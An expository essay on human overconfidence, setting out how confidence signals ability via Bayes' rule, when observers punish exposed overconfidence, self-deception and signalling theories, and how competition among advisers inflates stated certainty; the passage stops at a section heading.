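Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the conditions under which confidence is a good guide to ability. Let *p* be the share of people who are able, *h* the share of able people who sound sure, and *f* the share of unable people who sound sure. The probability that a person who sounds sure is able is

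*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose half of people are able, and 80% of able people and 40% of unable people sound sure. The probability that someone who sounds sure is able is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. For someone who sounds unsure, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or one quarter, so listeners are right to pay attention to confidence.

Sounding sure is evidence of ability only to the extent that able people do it at a higher rate, *h*, than the rate for unable people, *f*. If everyone sounds sure, *h* and *f* are both 1, and the probability that a confident person is able stays at one half, as it was before anyone spoke. In the weight-guessing groups, the confidence cues had no detectable relationship to skill, so *h* and *f* were probably close to equal and observers should have concluded little from the cues.

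A person who sounds sure is less likely to be able when few people are able. If one person in ten is able, and 80% of able people sound sure compared with 40% of everyone else, then the probability that a person who sounds sure is able is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. That is nearly double the 10% chance for a person picked at random, but a listener who assumes she is able will usually be wrong.

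Even when confidence is a useful guide to ability, unable people have a lot to gain from sounding sure. In the original example, able people sound sure 80% of the time and unable people 40%. A listener choosing between one adviser of each kind follows the surer one, or tosses a coin if they sound alike. She will choose the able adviser 70% of the time, compared with 50% if she ignored confidence. But the unable adviser's chance of being chosen is 60% if he sounds sure and only 10% if he does not.

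### The case for trusting confident people

One objection to calling this a mistake is that following confidence is often the best a listener can do, as Thomas and McFadyen's theory implies. The experiments with shapes support this. In a pilot study, people with weak evidence who worked alone chose the target shape 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. After talking, pairs agreed on it about 85% of the time. A listener who distrusted all confidence would have lost most of that gain.

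But the argument assumes that the speaker and listener want the same thing and that the speaker's confidence matches her evidence. Most people know to be careful when the first assumption fails. As Pulford and colleagues point out, a used-car dealer's confidence in a car is unlikely to persuade a customer, because the dealer profits from the sale. An overconfident colleague is harder to guard against. Her confidence exceeds her evidence, but she wants the group to succeed and believes what she says, so her listeners have no ulterior motive to suspect.

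Deference can also make the original error worse. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, note that group members treat status, including rank and seniority, as a sign of reliability. Someone who gained status by sounding sure may later win arguments because of that status, and her listeners may count the status as separate evidence of her ability.

### What observers would need to know

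A listener could judge ability better if she knew how common confidence was in the setting. Almost every applicant tries to sound sure in a job interview, so confidence there should count for less than it does among colleagues who freely admit ignorance.

Observers would also benefit from knowing how a speaker's confidence varies. Bang and Frith distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how well a person's confidence separates her correct beliefs from her incorrect ones. A man who says he is 90% sure of everything has no resolution, so his confidence doesn't help observers decide which of his claims to trust. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers whose confidence varied more seemed more expert, which suggests that some people look for variation.

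Observers can also check confidence by asking for reasons. Bang and Frith report that discussion works very well in small groups with no time pressure, because members who argue for an opinion reveal the evidence behind it. People are generally swayed more easily by a good argument than by a confident assertion, which may be why misplaced confidence brought so little advantage in Brand and Mesoudi's groups in Cornwall. Discussion works less well when reasons are hard to put into words, as when guessing weights.

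A group can also avoid weighing confidence. Bang and Frith describe a procedure in which each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will agree, and the group chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% correctly say Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 90% of the group to agree. Those who say Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake, and expect only 30% to agree. On average, the group predicts that 18% will say Canberra, but 40% do, so the group chooses Canberra. This procedure can outperform both majority voting and giving more weight to confident people, but it depends on some members knowing why the others are likely to be wrong.

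The most direct evidence would be a record of how often a speaker has been right when she sounded sure. Members of the weight-guessing groups had no such record for each other, and employers rarely have one for the strangers they interview.

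## What happens when real performance is revealed

People often judge a colleague by how confident she seems when they don't know how accurate she has been. They may learn this later, when test scores come in or a product she recommended fails to sell. If her status then fell below that of an equally able but more modest colleague, overconfidence would be a poor way to gain respect. Early psychological studies of this conflicted. In one set, groups did not demote members who turned out to be overconfident. In another, confident witnesses lost more credibility than cautious ones for the same mistake.

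### Groups that did not demote overconfident members

In the three studies of *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore compared people's status before and after others learned how well they had really done. They either measured people's overconfidence in a group or varied how confident people seemed through behaviour such as tone of voice and posture.

Confident people had higher status at first, whether or not their ability justified it. When group members received clear information about everyone's performance, they still viewed the overconfident people positively, and those people did not fall below accurate self-judges in status. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore concluded that the status people gain from overconfidence outweighs any status they lose when their real performance is revealed.

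This is a claim about net status, which can rise even if exposure does some damage. Suppose a woman gains three points of status through overconfidence, then loses one when her colleagues learn how well she really performs. She is still two points ahead of where an accurate view of herself would have left her. To find out whether overconfidence helped her, we have to compare her with an equally able person who judged herself accurately. Comparing her with her own earlier peak would make overconfidence look worse for her than it was.

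Net status also depends on how long each stage lasts. If an overconfident person leads an accurate colleague by three points for a month and then trails by one point for a year, she has lost more than she gained. Ratings taken shortly after her real performance is revealed can't show whether she gained or lost overall. A study can also easily miss a small penalty, so failing to detect one doesn't prove there was none.

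### Witnesses who lost credibility

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, reports two experiments with college students. The British Psychological Society describes one in which two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the less confident witness more credible.

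Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal. The researchers concluded that listeners were judging each witness's calibration, or how well her confidence matched her accuracy. A witness who is sure of something false gives listeners reason to doubt everything else she is sure of.

We can use Bayes' rule to see why it is reasonable to trust a witness less after she is wrong about something she was sure of. Suppose a listener thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful witnesses are right 95% of the time when they sound sure, and careless ones 60%, so a confident statement has about a 78% chance of being true. If the witness then makes a confident mistake, the probability that she is careful drops from 50% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.2), or about 11%. Her next confident statement has only a 64% chance of being true.

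Suppose instead that the witness had said she was unsure about the thing she got wrong. If careful and careless witnesses are right equally often when unsure, the mistake doesn't help the listener tell which kind she is. Her next confident statement still has a 78% chance of being true, so admitting doubt has protected her credibility.

In two follow-up experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The researchers argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they get evidence of a person's calibration, and then rely on that evidence instead.

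### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

Tenney later worked with Anderson and Moore, whose group studies had found no penalty, to explain why their results differed. The witnesses had put their confidence into words, whereas people in the group studies had mostly shown it through their manner. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, proposed that observers punish overconfidence more when people express it in words than when they express it through their manner, including their tone and volume of voice.

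In their first experiment, 444 people recruited online guessed emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose one of two partners for a round in which the pair's average score would determine their chances of winning $50. Some participants read what the candidates had said about their performance in a practice round. The confident candidate said he had done excellently and better than the vast majority, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

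Participants chose a partner, learned that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round, and chose again. Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harder task, with female candidates, and with students in a laboratory, some of whom met the candidates in person.

| Version | Chose the candidate who stated confidence: before scores | After scores | Chose the candidate who showed confidence by manner: before scores | After scores |
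|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Harder task | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Female candidates | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Laboratory | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

At first, confidence helped candidates about equally, whether they claimed to do well or just looked confident. Once participants learned the scores, most turned away from candidates who had claimed to do well but stayed with those who had only looked confident. In the laboratory version, both candidates had average scores, so claiming to be much better than average was enough to lose support.

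The candidates' ratings suggest that punishment only partly explains this. In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they wanted each candidate as a partner. After the scores came out, the man who had claimed to excel and the man who had only looked confident had almost the same rating, 2.80 and 2.82. The cautious candidates differed far more, because the one who had predicted a low score stayed at 3.19 while the one who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45.

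By this measure, about two thirds of the difference between words and manner came from the cautious candidates. Participants seem to have given the man who predicted his low score credit for knowing himself, but not the man who was merely timid. The pattern was similar with female candidates. In the laboratory version, the drop in the confident candidate's own rating mattered more. It was 0.89 points if he had stated his confidence and 0.41 if he had shown it in person.

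People who doubt their abilities may do better to state their doubts than to look unsure. The outcome for an overconfident person also depends on whom observers compare them with. Someone whose boasts are exposed may lose little standing but still lose the job to a rival who was honest about his abilities.

### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, the ability to credibly deny having made a claim that proved false. Someone who says he is 95% sure of a forecast has made a claim that others can check. If he instead speaks loudly and interrupts his rivals, his colleagues cannot tell how sure he is, or whether his manner reflects confidence at all. They therefore cannot easily show that he was overconfident if the forecast fails.

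Whether people can later deny a claim depends on more than whether they made it in words or through their manner. Someone who nods eagerly when asked whether she has finished a report can't easily deny having answered yes. A driver who asks a police officer whether there is "some way we can take care of the ticket" can deny having offered a bribe.

The third experiment tested whether denial is more believable from people who have shown their confidence only through manner. After the scores came out, both candidates said they had expected to do badly and had never been confident. The 462 participants rated how believable the candidates were from 1 to 6. The confident candidate's denial averaged 3.63 if he had shown his confidence through manner and 2.33 if he had stated it, unsurprisingly, since in the second case he was contradicting his own words. The experiment shows that a confident manner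 is easier to deny than a confident claim, but it doesn't show that this is why people overlook a confident manner.

A fourth experiment tested the cause more directly by keeping the behaviour the same and changing which task participants thought they were seeing. Participants watched videos of two men who introduced themselves and then answered questions on a tablet, one nodding and tapping fluently, the other hesitating. The researchers told some participants that the men were taking the emotion test and others that they were rating products online. Everyone then learned that both men had done badly on the emotion test.

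Among participants who thought they had watched the test, the share who chose the confident man fell from 83% to 47%. Among those who thought he was rating products, it fell from 77% to 63%. The description of the task made a difference, which suggests that people did not simply find a bold manner attractive enough to forgive.

The problem with this test is that a man who rates products confidently has claimed nothing about his ability to read faces. Participants may therefore not have thought him overconfident about it, in which case he had nothing to deny.

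The fifth experiment dealt with this by asking observers how confident they thought each person was about the task. In it, 302 students played managers and watched five-second clips of two advisers, each recommending two business decisions. One adviser seemed sure of both, and the other seemed sure of only one. Each adviser turned out to be right once and wrong once. Some students watched with the sound on, so they could connect the adviser's tone to each decision. Others also read a statement of how confident he was, and a third group watched without sound.

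| What students saw | Preferred the confident adviser before outcomes | After outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound and written statement | 71% | 42% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% |
| Silent video | 73% | 56% |

Students who watched the silent video still rated the confident adviser as surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6), so they had noticed confidence that the outcomes did not justify. But students who watched with sound rated him as surer still, above 5.3. When the researchers adjusted for how sure the advisers seemed, the difference between the silent video and the version with a written statement shrank and was no longer statistically significant. People who show overconfidence through their manner may therefore escape punishment partly because manner conveys a weaker claim, and partly because they can deny having made it. Tenney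 and colleagues regard these two explanations as closely related, since a person has little room for denial when observers strongly link his confidence to a particular decision.

After the outcomes were revealed, students rated the silent adviser and the cautious adviser about equally competent, at 3.50 and 3.53 out of 6. In the earlier experiments, candidates with a confident manner had kept a small lead. The evidence that observers punish a confident manner less than confident words is therefore stronger than the evidence that a confident manner still helps once real performance is known.

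The candidates who claimed to have beaten most people showed overplacement, and the adviser who was too sure of his decisions showed overprecision. Observers reacted to both kinds of overconfidence in much the same way, perhaps because few people outside psychology distinguish between them.

### Confidence as a commitment

These results fit the idea that a confident statement is a commitment. The speaker stakes some of her reputation on a claim, and listeners who act on it can hold her to it. The psychologist DePaulo, whose work Tenney and colleagues draw on, argued that people are less accountable for their nonverbal behavior than for their words, because they cannot see it themselves and others find it hard to describe. A colleague can repeat a boast word for word much more easily than he can describe exactly how the speaker leaned back in her chair, so a false boast can damage her reputation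 even with people who never heard it.

If listeners enforce the commitment, they can keep stated confidence fairly honest. Suppose a speaker gains one point of status whenever a confident claim proves right and loses three whenever one proves wrong, while cautious claims leave her status unchanged. If *p* is her chance of being right, sounding sure pays on average only when

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0

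so *p* must be above three quarters. Listeners who know this can infer that a sensible speaker who sounds sure has at least a 75% chance of being right.

The penalty works less well on overconfident people because they are sincere. A woman who thinks she has a 90% chance of being right expects to gain 0.6 points from each confident claim. If her real chance is 60%, she loses 0.6 points on average. The penalty would deter a bluffer who knew the true figure, but she will keep making confident claims and losing points until experience changes her mind. She can avoid the penalty if she expresses the same certainty only through her manner, or if listeners never find out that she was wrong.

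Listeners should give more weight to a checkable claim than to a confident manner, since the speaker risks more by making it. But in Tenney and colleagues' first experiment, participants responded to both at nearly the same rate. Before the scores came out, 68% chose the candidate who said he had excelled, and 69% chose the one who had only looked sure of himself.

### Appearing to want status

Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, also found that observers gave less status to people who seemed to want it more, across five preregistered studies with 1,811 people in total. They note that anthropologists have seen this in traditional societies such as the Navajo and the Zuni, who keep people who strongly desire status out of authority because they seem less trustworthy.

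In the first two studies, 164 and 352 working adults rated three of their colleagues. Colleagues who seemed to care more about status got slightly less of it, with standardised coefficients of −0.12 and −0.14. They also seemed less honest, altruistic and warm-hearted, and this relationship was stronger (−0.29 and −0.31). In the larger study, the penalty for seeming to want status was greater for women (−0.25) than for men (−0.09).

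Ratings of colleagues cannot show whether seeming to want status lowers a person's standing, since people may attribute selfish motives to colleagues they already dislike. Choi and Anderson therefore asked 606 people to imagine working with a hard-working and pleasant colleague. Some read that the colleague behaved this way out of a desire for status, others that it was out of a desire for achievement, and the rest read nothing about motives. In this experiment and two later ones, people gave lower status to characters who wanted status more. Choi and Anderson think this is mainly because people expect such characters not to use their abilities for the group's benefit.

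An earlier study had found the opposite, that people who seemed to want status received more of it. Choi and Anderson suggest this was because the study's measure also included wanting other people's approval, which observers may like.

None of these studies measured overconfidence, but Mayiwar and colleagues found that people with a stronger desire for status tend to be more overconfident. An overconfident person who talks mainly about how good she is may therefore lose respect before anyone checks her claims. If she is just as confident but talks about the group's problem, her colleagues can more easily believe she is trying to help. This may be one reason overconfident people in the weight-guessing groups gained status by contributing to the task and not by boasting.

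### Conditions for punishing overconfidence

Observers can punish overconfidence most easily when someone has made a specific claim and they later learn whether it was true. In the study by Tenney and colleagues, two candidates made specific claims, and participants compared them side by side with clear information about performance. Workplaces seldom provide such clear information. When a product fails, the manager who championed it can blame the market or the sales team, and nobody sees what would have happened under a more cautious manager. Tenney and colleagues point out that people can also regain deniability by calling test results inaccurate or discrediting whoever reports the error.

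Observers must also remember what the person claimed. In the first experiment, the researchers reprinted the candidates' statements just before giving the scores, so nobody had to recall them. Over months, colleagues may forget how sure someone sounded, unless the claim is in writing. But if they have seen her in many situations, they may be able to tell when she is surer than usual. Tenney and colleagues expect strangers, job applicants, consultants and presidential candidates to gain most from a bold manner, since observers haven't seen how they usually behave.

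Observers who know and remember a person's real performance can reject that person only if someone else is available. Every participant in these experiments could pick an equally skilled, more cautious person without penalty, yet between 36% and 42% still picked the candidate who had made a false claim about his performance. Team members often can't choose their manager, so they may lose respect for her when her forecasts fail and still have to carry out her plans.

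## Does believing one's own exaggeration make it more persuasive?

A person who wants others to think highly of her could lie about her abilities. Overconfidence can win her the same respect, but because she believes the exaggeration, she acts on it and may take on work that a liar would know to avoid. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that the false belief can be worth this risk, because sincere people are harder to catch exaggerating.

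### The case for self-deception

According to Trivers, people often gain by deceiving others. A man who convinces an employer or a rival that he is more capable than he is may get a job or avoid a fight. People lose out when they are fooled, so they look for signs of lying, such as hesitation, a strained voice or a forced smile. Someone who believes his own false claim has nothing to hide and shows fewer of these signs. Natural selection can therefore favour people who deceive themselves, as long as they gain more from convincing others than they lose by acting on the false belief.

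In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers added two further advantages of believing one's own lies. A believer avoids the mental effort of keeping track of both the truth and the story. Others may also punish him less if they find out, since an honest mistake is easier to forgive than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers extended the argument from particular lies to self-image in general. People who flatter themselves can show more confidence than they should and benefit socially from it.

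Heifetz and colleagues made a related mathematical argument in 2007. According to *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019), the result is that there is no reason to expect evolution to produce accurate beliefs once people's beliefs about themselves affect how others see them.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a woman overrates her ability by *s*. Other people's higher opinion of her is worth *bs*, and her bad decisions cost her *cs*². The cost rises with the square of *s* because someone who overrates herself slightly goes wrong only on close calls, where the wrong choice does little harm. Someone who overrates herself a lot makes more mistakes, and worse ones. Her net gain is

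*bs* − *cs*²

which is largest when *s* = *b*/(2*c*). If *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, she does best by overrating herself by 1, which leaves her 1 point better off than an accurate person. If she overrates herself by 3, she ends up 3 points worse off. As long as *b* is above zero, some overconfidence beats none.

### Objections to the theory

In laboratory studies, people detect lies only slightly better than chance. If they are as bad at it in ordinary life, liars can get all the benefits of deception without the drawbacks of a false belief, and they seldom need to deceive themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, reply that laboratory studies probably understate how well people detect lies told by a spouse or a job applicant. Defenders of the theory that self-deception helps people deceive others could also say that observers do badly because deceivers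 have become so good at fooling them. But then the theory would fit both good and bad lie detection, so neither could count against it.

Another difficulty is that self-deception seems to require both knowing the truth and not knowing it. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that parts of the mind can work separately, so a person may hold an accurate memory or attitude unconsciously and a flattering one consciously. Overconfidence does not require this separation. A student who checks only the answers she feels sure about will overestimate her score without ever having known the true one, even unconsciously.

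The theory also lacked direct evidence. Sympathetic commentators noted that von Hippel and Trivers relied mainly on studies of how people bias their own thinking, because few researchers had tested whether this helped them deceive others. Any such test has to separate three claims: that wanting to persuade others raises people's opinion of themselves, that a higher opinion of themselves makes them more persuasive, and that humans evolved the bias because it made them more persuasive.

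### Wanting to persuade others raises self-belief

Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles and placed them in anonymous groups of four. They told half of them, the "contestants", that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short interviews that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, with payments that rewarded honest answers.

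Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so their estimates of their chance of being there should have averaged 50%. The average was 57.8% among people who knew nothing about the interviews and 62.0% among contestants. Both groups overplaced themselves, and the prospect of persuading someone increased the overplacement by about half.

This result is fragile, because excluding one unusually modest person in the comparison group, who put their own chance at 5%, makes the difference statistically insignificant. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or wanting to appear consistent to the experimenters, and found no evidence for them.

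Soldà and colleagues varied the order of two tasks in an online experiment with 600 Americans. All participants began by answering 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then estimated their own performance, with payment for accuracy, before writing an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay first. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with 100 students in an Australian laboratory.

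| Experiment | Participants | What they estimated | Increase with a motive to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, first | 288 | Chance of being in the top two of four | 4.2 points |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, follow-up | 400 | Chance of being in the top two of four | 6.4 points |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | 600 | Share of other participants they beat | 3.1 points |
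| Soldà and colleagues, laboratory | 100 | Share of other participants they beat | 6.8 points (not statistically significant) |

The two designs test slightly different things. The contestants in Munich gave their estimates before trying to persuade anyone, so only the prospect of having to persuade could have affected them. The essay writers had already made the case for themselves, and may have become more confident by dwelling on the questions they found easy.

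Online participants as a whole slightly underestimated their scores but overestimated their rank by about 20 points. Moore and Healy's model predicts this combination for an easy test, and the average participant got about 24 questions right. People who wrote the essay first estimated their scores 0.65 questions higher. The motive to persuade therefore seems to have made people less pessimistic about their scores and more overconfident about their rank.

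Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those who were about to write the essay chose questions on which they had done better than the people aiming for accuracy did on theirs (79.7% correct against 67.4%). Online, the gap came mainly from the people aiming for accuracy, who checked questions they had found difficult, which is a sensible way to find out how they had done. In the laboratory, the essay writers did seek good news, as their success rate was 11.9 points higher on the questions they chose than on the whole test. Soldà and colleagues had also predicted that choosing feedback would widen the difference in confidence between the groups, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

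### Private belief and persuasion

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether private confidence makes people more persuasive by giving contestants partly random feedback. A computer showed each contestant a coloured ball, which had a 75% chance of being black for those in the top two and a 25% chance for the others. Black was therefore good news, but contestants who had performed equally well could see different colours by chance and go into the interviews with different levels of confidence.

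In each interview, a contestant stated in a single sentence his chance of being in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study his face and posture, and later estimated his real chance, with a possible €10 reward for accuracy. Each extra percentage point of the contestant's private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57).

Part of this effect could have come from contestants' claims, since a more confident person may state a higher number. When Schwardmann and van der Weele adjusted for the number each contestant stated, the effect of private confidence fell only to 0.29 (0.03 to 0.55). Employers thus seem to have given more credit to contestants who believed their claims than to those who made the same claims with less conviction. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing a sincere exaggeration with a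 bluff. The interval is wide, though, and good news may also have put contestants in a better mood, which employers could have mistaken for ability.

The advantage from self-deception itself was small. If expecting an interview raises contestants' private confidence by 4 to 6 points, and each point adds 0.32 to their rating, they would gain about 1.3 to 2 points on the employers' 100-point scale. A small advantage could still matter over many interviews, or many generations, if the false belief does little harm.

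Trivers's theory also predicts that sincerity helps more when observers are good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying. The estimated effect of contestants' private confidence in those sessions was negative (−0.25, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.10). But by chance, very few contestants in this group saw a ball of the wrong colour, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from real performance. They do not think the result can be interpreted, so the prediction remains untested.

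In the experiment by Soldà and colleagues, online reviewers guessed that people who wrote their essays before estimating their scores had answered about half a question more correctly than people who estimated first. In the laboratory, the difference was about one question and not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the greater persuasiveness to the writers' confidence, but the order of the tasks could have affected the essays in other ways. Someone who has just tried to estimate her score accurately may write more cautiously even if her opinion of herself has not changed. Reviewers could not see or hear the writers, so any advantage did not come from hiding nervousness.

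*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) tested the theory outside the laboratory by comparing students' predictions of their own grades with observers' opinions of them. The observers overrated the overconfident students. Schwardmann and van der Weele object that such a correlation cannot show whether the overconfidence or the high opinions came first, or rule out that something else, such as good looks, caused both. The study of MBA students had the same weakness.

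This kind of comparison has another problem, because "overconfident" and "overrated" are both measured against the same grade. Suppose a researcher subtracts a student's grade *X* from her self-rating *S* and from her classmates' rating *P*. A student who was unlucky in the exam will then look both overconfident and overrated. Even if *S*, *P* and *X* were unrelated and had equal variance, the correlation between *S* − *X* and *P* − *X* would be 0.5. Random feedback avoids this problem, so the experiment with coloured balls is better evidence that belief makes people more persuasive.

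### Whether the bias evolved for this purpose

The experiments suggest that wanting to persuade others raises people's belief in themselves, and that this belief makes them more persuasive. The effects are modest, though, and the evidence for the second claim comes mainly from a single experiment with random feedback. The experiments also provide little evidence about evolution. Natural selection could explain why contestants changed their opinion of themselves within minutes of hearing about a reward, but so could learning. A child whose parents and teachers respond well when she sounds sure of herself may learn to believe in herself whenever she has an audience.

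Tymula's twin study suggests that genes contribute to differences in overconfidence, but it doesn't show what advantage, if any, those genes gave. Evidence from many societies would help, since a bias that evolved in our distant ancestors should be widespread, but Darwinian Business' *The evolutionary logic of overconfidence* points out that everyone in the Munich experiments was a student in Germany. Overconfidence could also have evolved for reasons other than persuasion. Discover's *The Too Sure Thing* describes a model in which people who overrate themselves claim resources that hesitant rivals leave alone.

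### Overconfidence as a costly signal

Trivers explained why sincere people seem sincere, but sincerity shows only that a speaker believes what she says. If most people overrate themselves, listeners should discount even honest claims. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that Trivers's theory leaves out this problem. They propose that overconfidence evolved to inform others about real ability, and that listeners are right to give it some weight.

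Their theory begins with listeners who do discount what they hear. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, de Meza says that "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated." The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone overrates themselves by 1, and listeners subtract 1 from what they hear. An overconfident person then gains nothing from exaggerating and still loses 1 through her bad decisions, so she ends up at −1. An accurate person loses nothing through bad decisions, but listeners subtract 1 from her honest self-assessment too, so she loses 2 and ends up at −2. Everyone would be better off if everyone were accurate, but nobody gains by being the first to stop exaggerating.

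Confidence can still indicate ability because high self-belief is less harmful to able people. In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, Dawson and de Meza compare confidence to a peacock's tail, which is so heavy and conspicuous that only a healthy bird can survive with a large one. Their example is a novice driver who rates himself ten out of ten and is very likely to crash, while a near-expert with the same opinion of himself is much safer.

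In the example, someone who believes her ability is 9 overrates herself by 2 if it is really 7, at a loss of 4, and by 5 if it is really 4, at a loss of 25. Few people of low ability would gain enough from looking able to make up for a loss that large. Dawson and de Meza add that able people benefit more from a good reputation, because confidence may get someone a job but ability determines how far she goes in it. If *b* is 4 for the person whose ability is 7 and 2 for the person whose ability is 4, their best levels of exaggeration are 2 and 1, so they believe their abilities are 9 and 5. Both are overconfident, but a listener would be right to think the first is abler.

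The theory assumes that overconfidence does less harm to abler people, which may not always be true, because abler people get the chance to make bigger mistakes. A novice climber who overrates himself falls off a practice wall, while an expert who does so may attempt a mountain that kills her. The theory also requires that overconfident people bear the consequences themselves. If a manager's employer pays for her bad decisions, high self-belief carries little risk for able and unable managers alike, and her colleagues learn less about her ability from it.

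### Reanalysing the Dunning-Kruger effect

The signalling theory appears to conflict with a 1999 study by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, in which people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated their performance most. If the least able people are the most overconfident, high self-belief looks like a poor sign of ability.

Dawson and de Meza argue that the finding comes largely from sorting people by their scores. Sorting makes lucky people look underconfident and unlucky people look overconfident, like the unlucky children in Hu and colleagues' memory task.

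Dawson and de Meza therefore compared people by the score they expected. In data from a replication of the original study with several thousand participants, those who expected higher scores performed better and were also more overconfident, as the signalling theory predicts.

Sorting by expectations can mislead in the opposite direction. If everyone scored exactly 5 but guessed at random between 3 and 7, the people with the highest expectations would be the most overconfident because they had guessed high. Dawson and de Meza say they treated randomness in scores and in predictions equally. Their conclusion depends on that adjustment, since the two simpler methods give opposite answers. Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that overconfidence harms able people less than others, which the theory requires for the signal to be credible.

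### How the predictions differ

According to self-deception theory, a false belief in one's own ability helps because it misleads observers, whereas according to signalling theory, observers who follow confident people choose abler ones on average. Anderson and colleagues' results from weight-guessing groups fit self-deception theory better, because the behaviours that made people look competent had no detectable link to skill. But guessing weights is an odd task, and confidence might be a better sign of general ability than of any one skill.

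The theories also differ on how easily overconfidence should change. Dawson and de Meza describe it as "hardwired", whereas under Trivers's theory it should increase when there is someone to persuade. It did increase in the Munich experiments, but even people with no prospect of an interview overestimated their chances by 4 to 8 points on average, so overconfidence could be partly fixed and partly flexible.

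Dawson and de Meza's theory also predicts that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, should offset some of the damage that overconfidence does by making people more cautious. People display their confidence and keep their caution to themselves, so they can impress others without taking every risk that their self-image suggests. If caution cancelled the damage completely, confidence would have no downside and anyone could fake it. Dawson and de Meza argue that caution can't cancel all the damage, because people would need a different level of it for every situation. This is plausible, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any amount of caution that doesn't cancel the damage completely.

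The theory may also explain why men tend to be more overconfident than women. Dawson suggests that women looked for partners with qualities that are hard to see, such as status and commitment, and that men evolved to advertise those qualities. Social pressure could produce the same difference even if Dawson is wrong. In one of Choi and Anderson's studies, colleagues penalised women more than men for seeming to want status, which would give women a reason to appear modest and perhaps to become so.

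## How rivalry between advisers and candidates pushes confidence up

A sole adviser gains by exaggerating only if the client would otherwise ignore her. When several advisers compete for the same client, each also has to consider how sure the others sound. An adviser with an accurate view of her own ability may then have to choose between exaggerating and losing business.

Suppose two equally able advisers serve 100 clients. If both state their confidence honestly, each gets 50. If only one exaggerates, he gets 80 and his rival gets 20, because most clients rely on the confidence heuristic. An adviser who turns out to be wrong about something he was sure of loses *c* clients.

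| Adviser's choice | Clients if the rival is honest | Clients if the rival exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 20 |
| Exaggerates | 80 − *c* | 50 − *c* |

If *c* is below 30, an adviser does better by exaggerating, whatever her rival does. If *c* is 10, both advisers exaggerate and each ends up with 40 clients, fewer than if both had been honest. Neither gains by becoming honest alone, because that would leave her with 20.

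Real advisers can also choose how much to exaggerate. If one claims to be 70% sure, a rival can claim 80%, and so on until both claim to be certain. Clients then learn nothing from stated confidence, and may stake too much on the advice if they take the claims at face value.

### An experimental market for advice

Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) tested whether competition pushes up advisers' confidence. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, after seeing how confident each one was. Advisers expressed their confidence as percentages. In an example from the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, an adviser gives a 70% chance that someone weighs between 170 and 179 pounds and spreads the other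 30% over other ranges. A more confident adviser would put almost all of the probability on one range.

Buyers favoured the more confident advisers, and the advice became more precise as the rounds went on. In a second experiment, each buyer dealt with a single adviser and could only accept or refuse the advice. These advisers were also overconfident, which helped them sell, but their confidence did not escalate. Competition therefore widened the gap between advisers' confidence and their accuracy.

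Feedback did not stop competition from pushing advisers' confidence up. Buyers held past mistakes against advisers in later rounds, but their preference for confidence was stronger. In a third experiment, competition raised overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others. If an adviser's rivals all sound certain, buyers may mistake her caution for ignorance, even if her past advice was good.

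This is the most direct evidence for the escalation, because the researchers varied whether advisers had rivals. But it comes from short games among volunteers, and a consultant who hopes to keep clients for decades has more to lose from a confident mistake. The experiments also measured the confidence that advisers expressed, which may have been more than they felt. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers, like people in general, tend to be too sure of their estimates, but may also exaggerate knowingly because they expect to benefit.

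### When clients can check an adviser's record

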